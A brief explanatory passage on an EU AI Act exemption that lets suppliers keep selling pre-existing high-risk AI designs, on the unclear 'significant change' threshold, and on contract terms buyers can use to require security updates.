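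Under the EU's AI Act, a supplier that puts a type of high-risk system on the market before the Act's duties begin may keep selling the same design without meeting them. A significant change to the design ends this exemption, but the EU leaves open how much retraining counts as significant. The exemption gives suppliers a reason to keep an old model in service when a safer one is available. A buyer can counter this with a contract that requires security updates for the system's whole service life, whether or not they trigger a new assessment.
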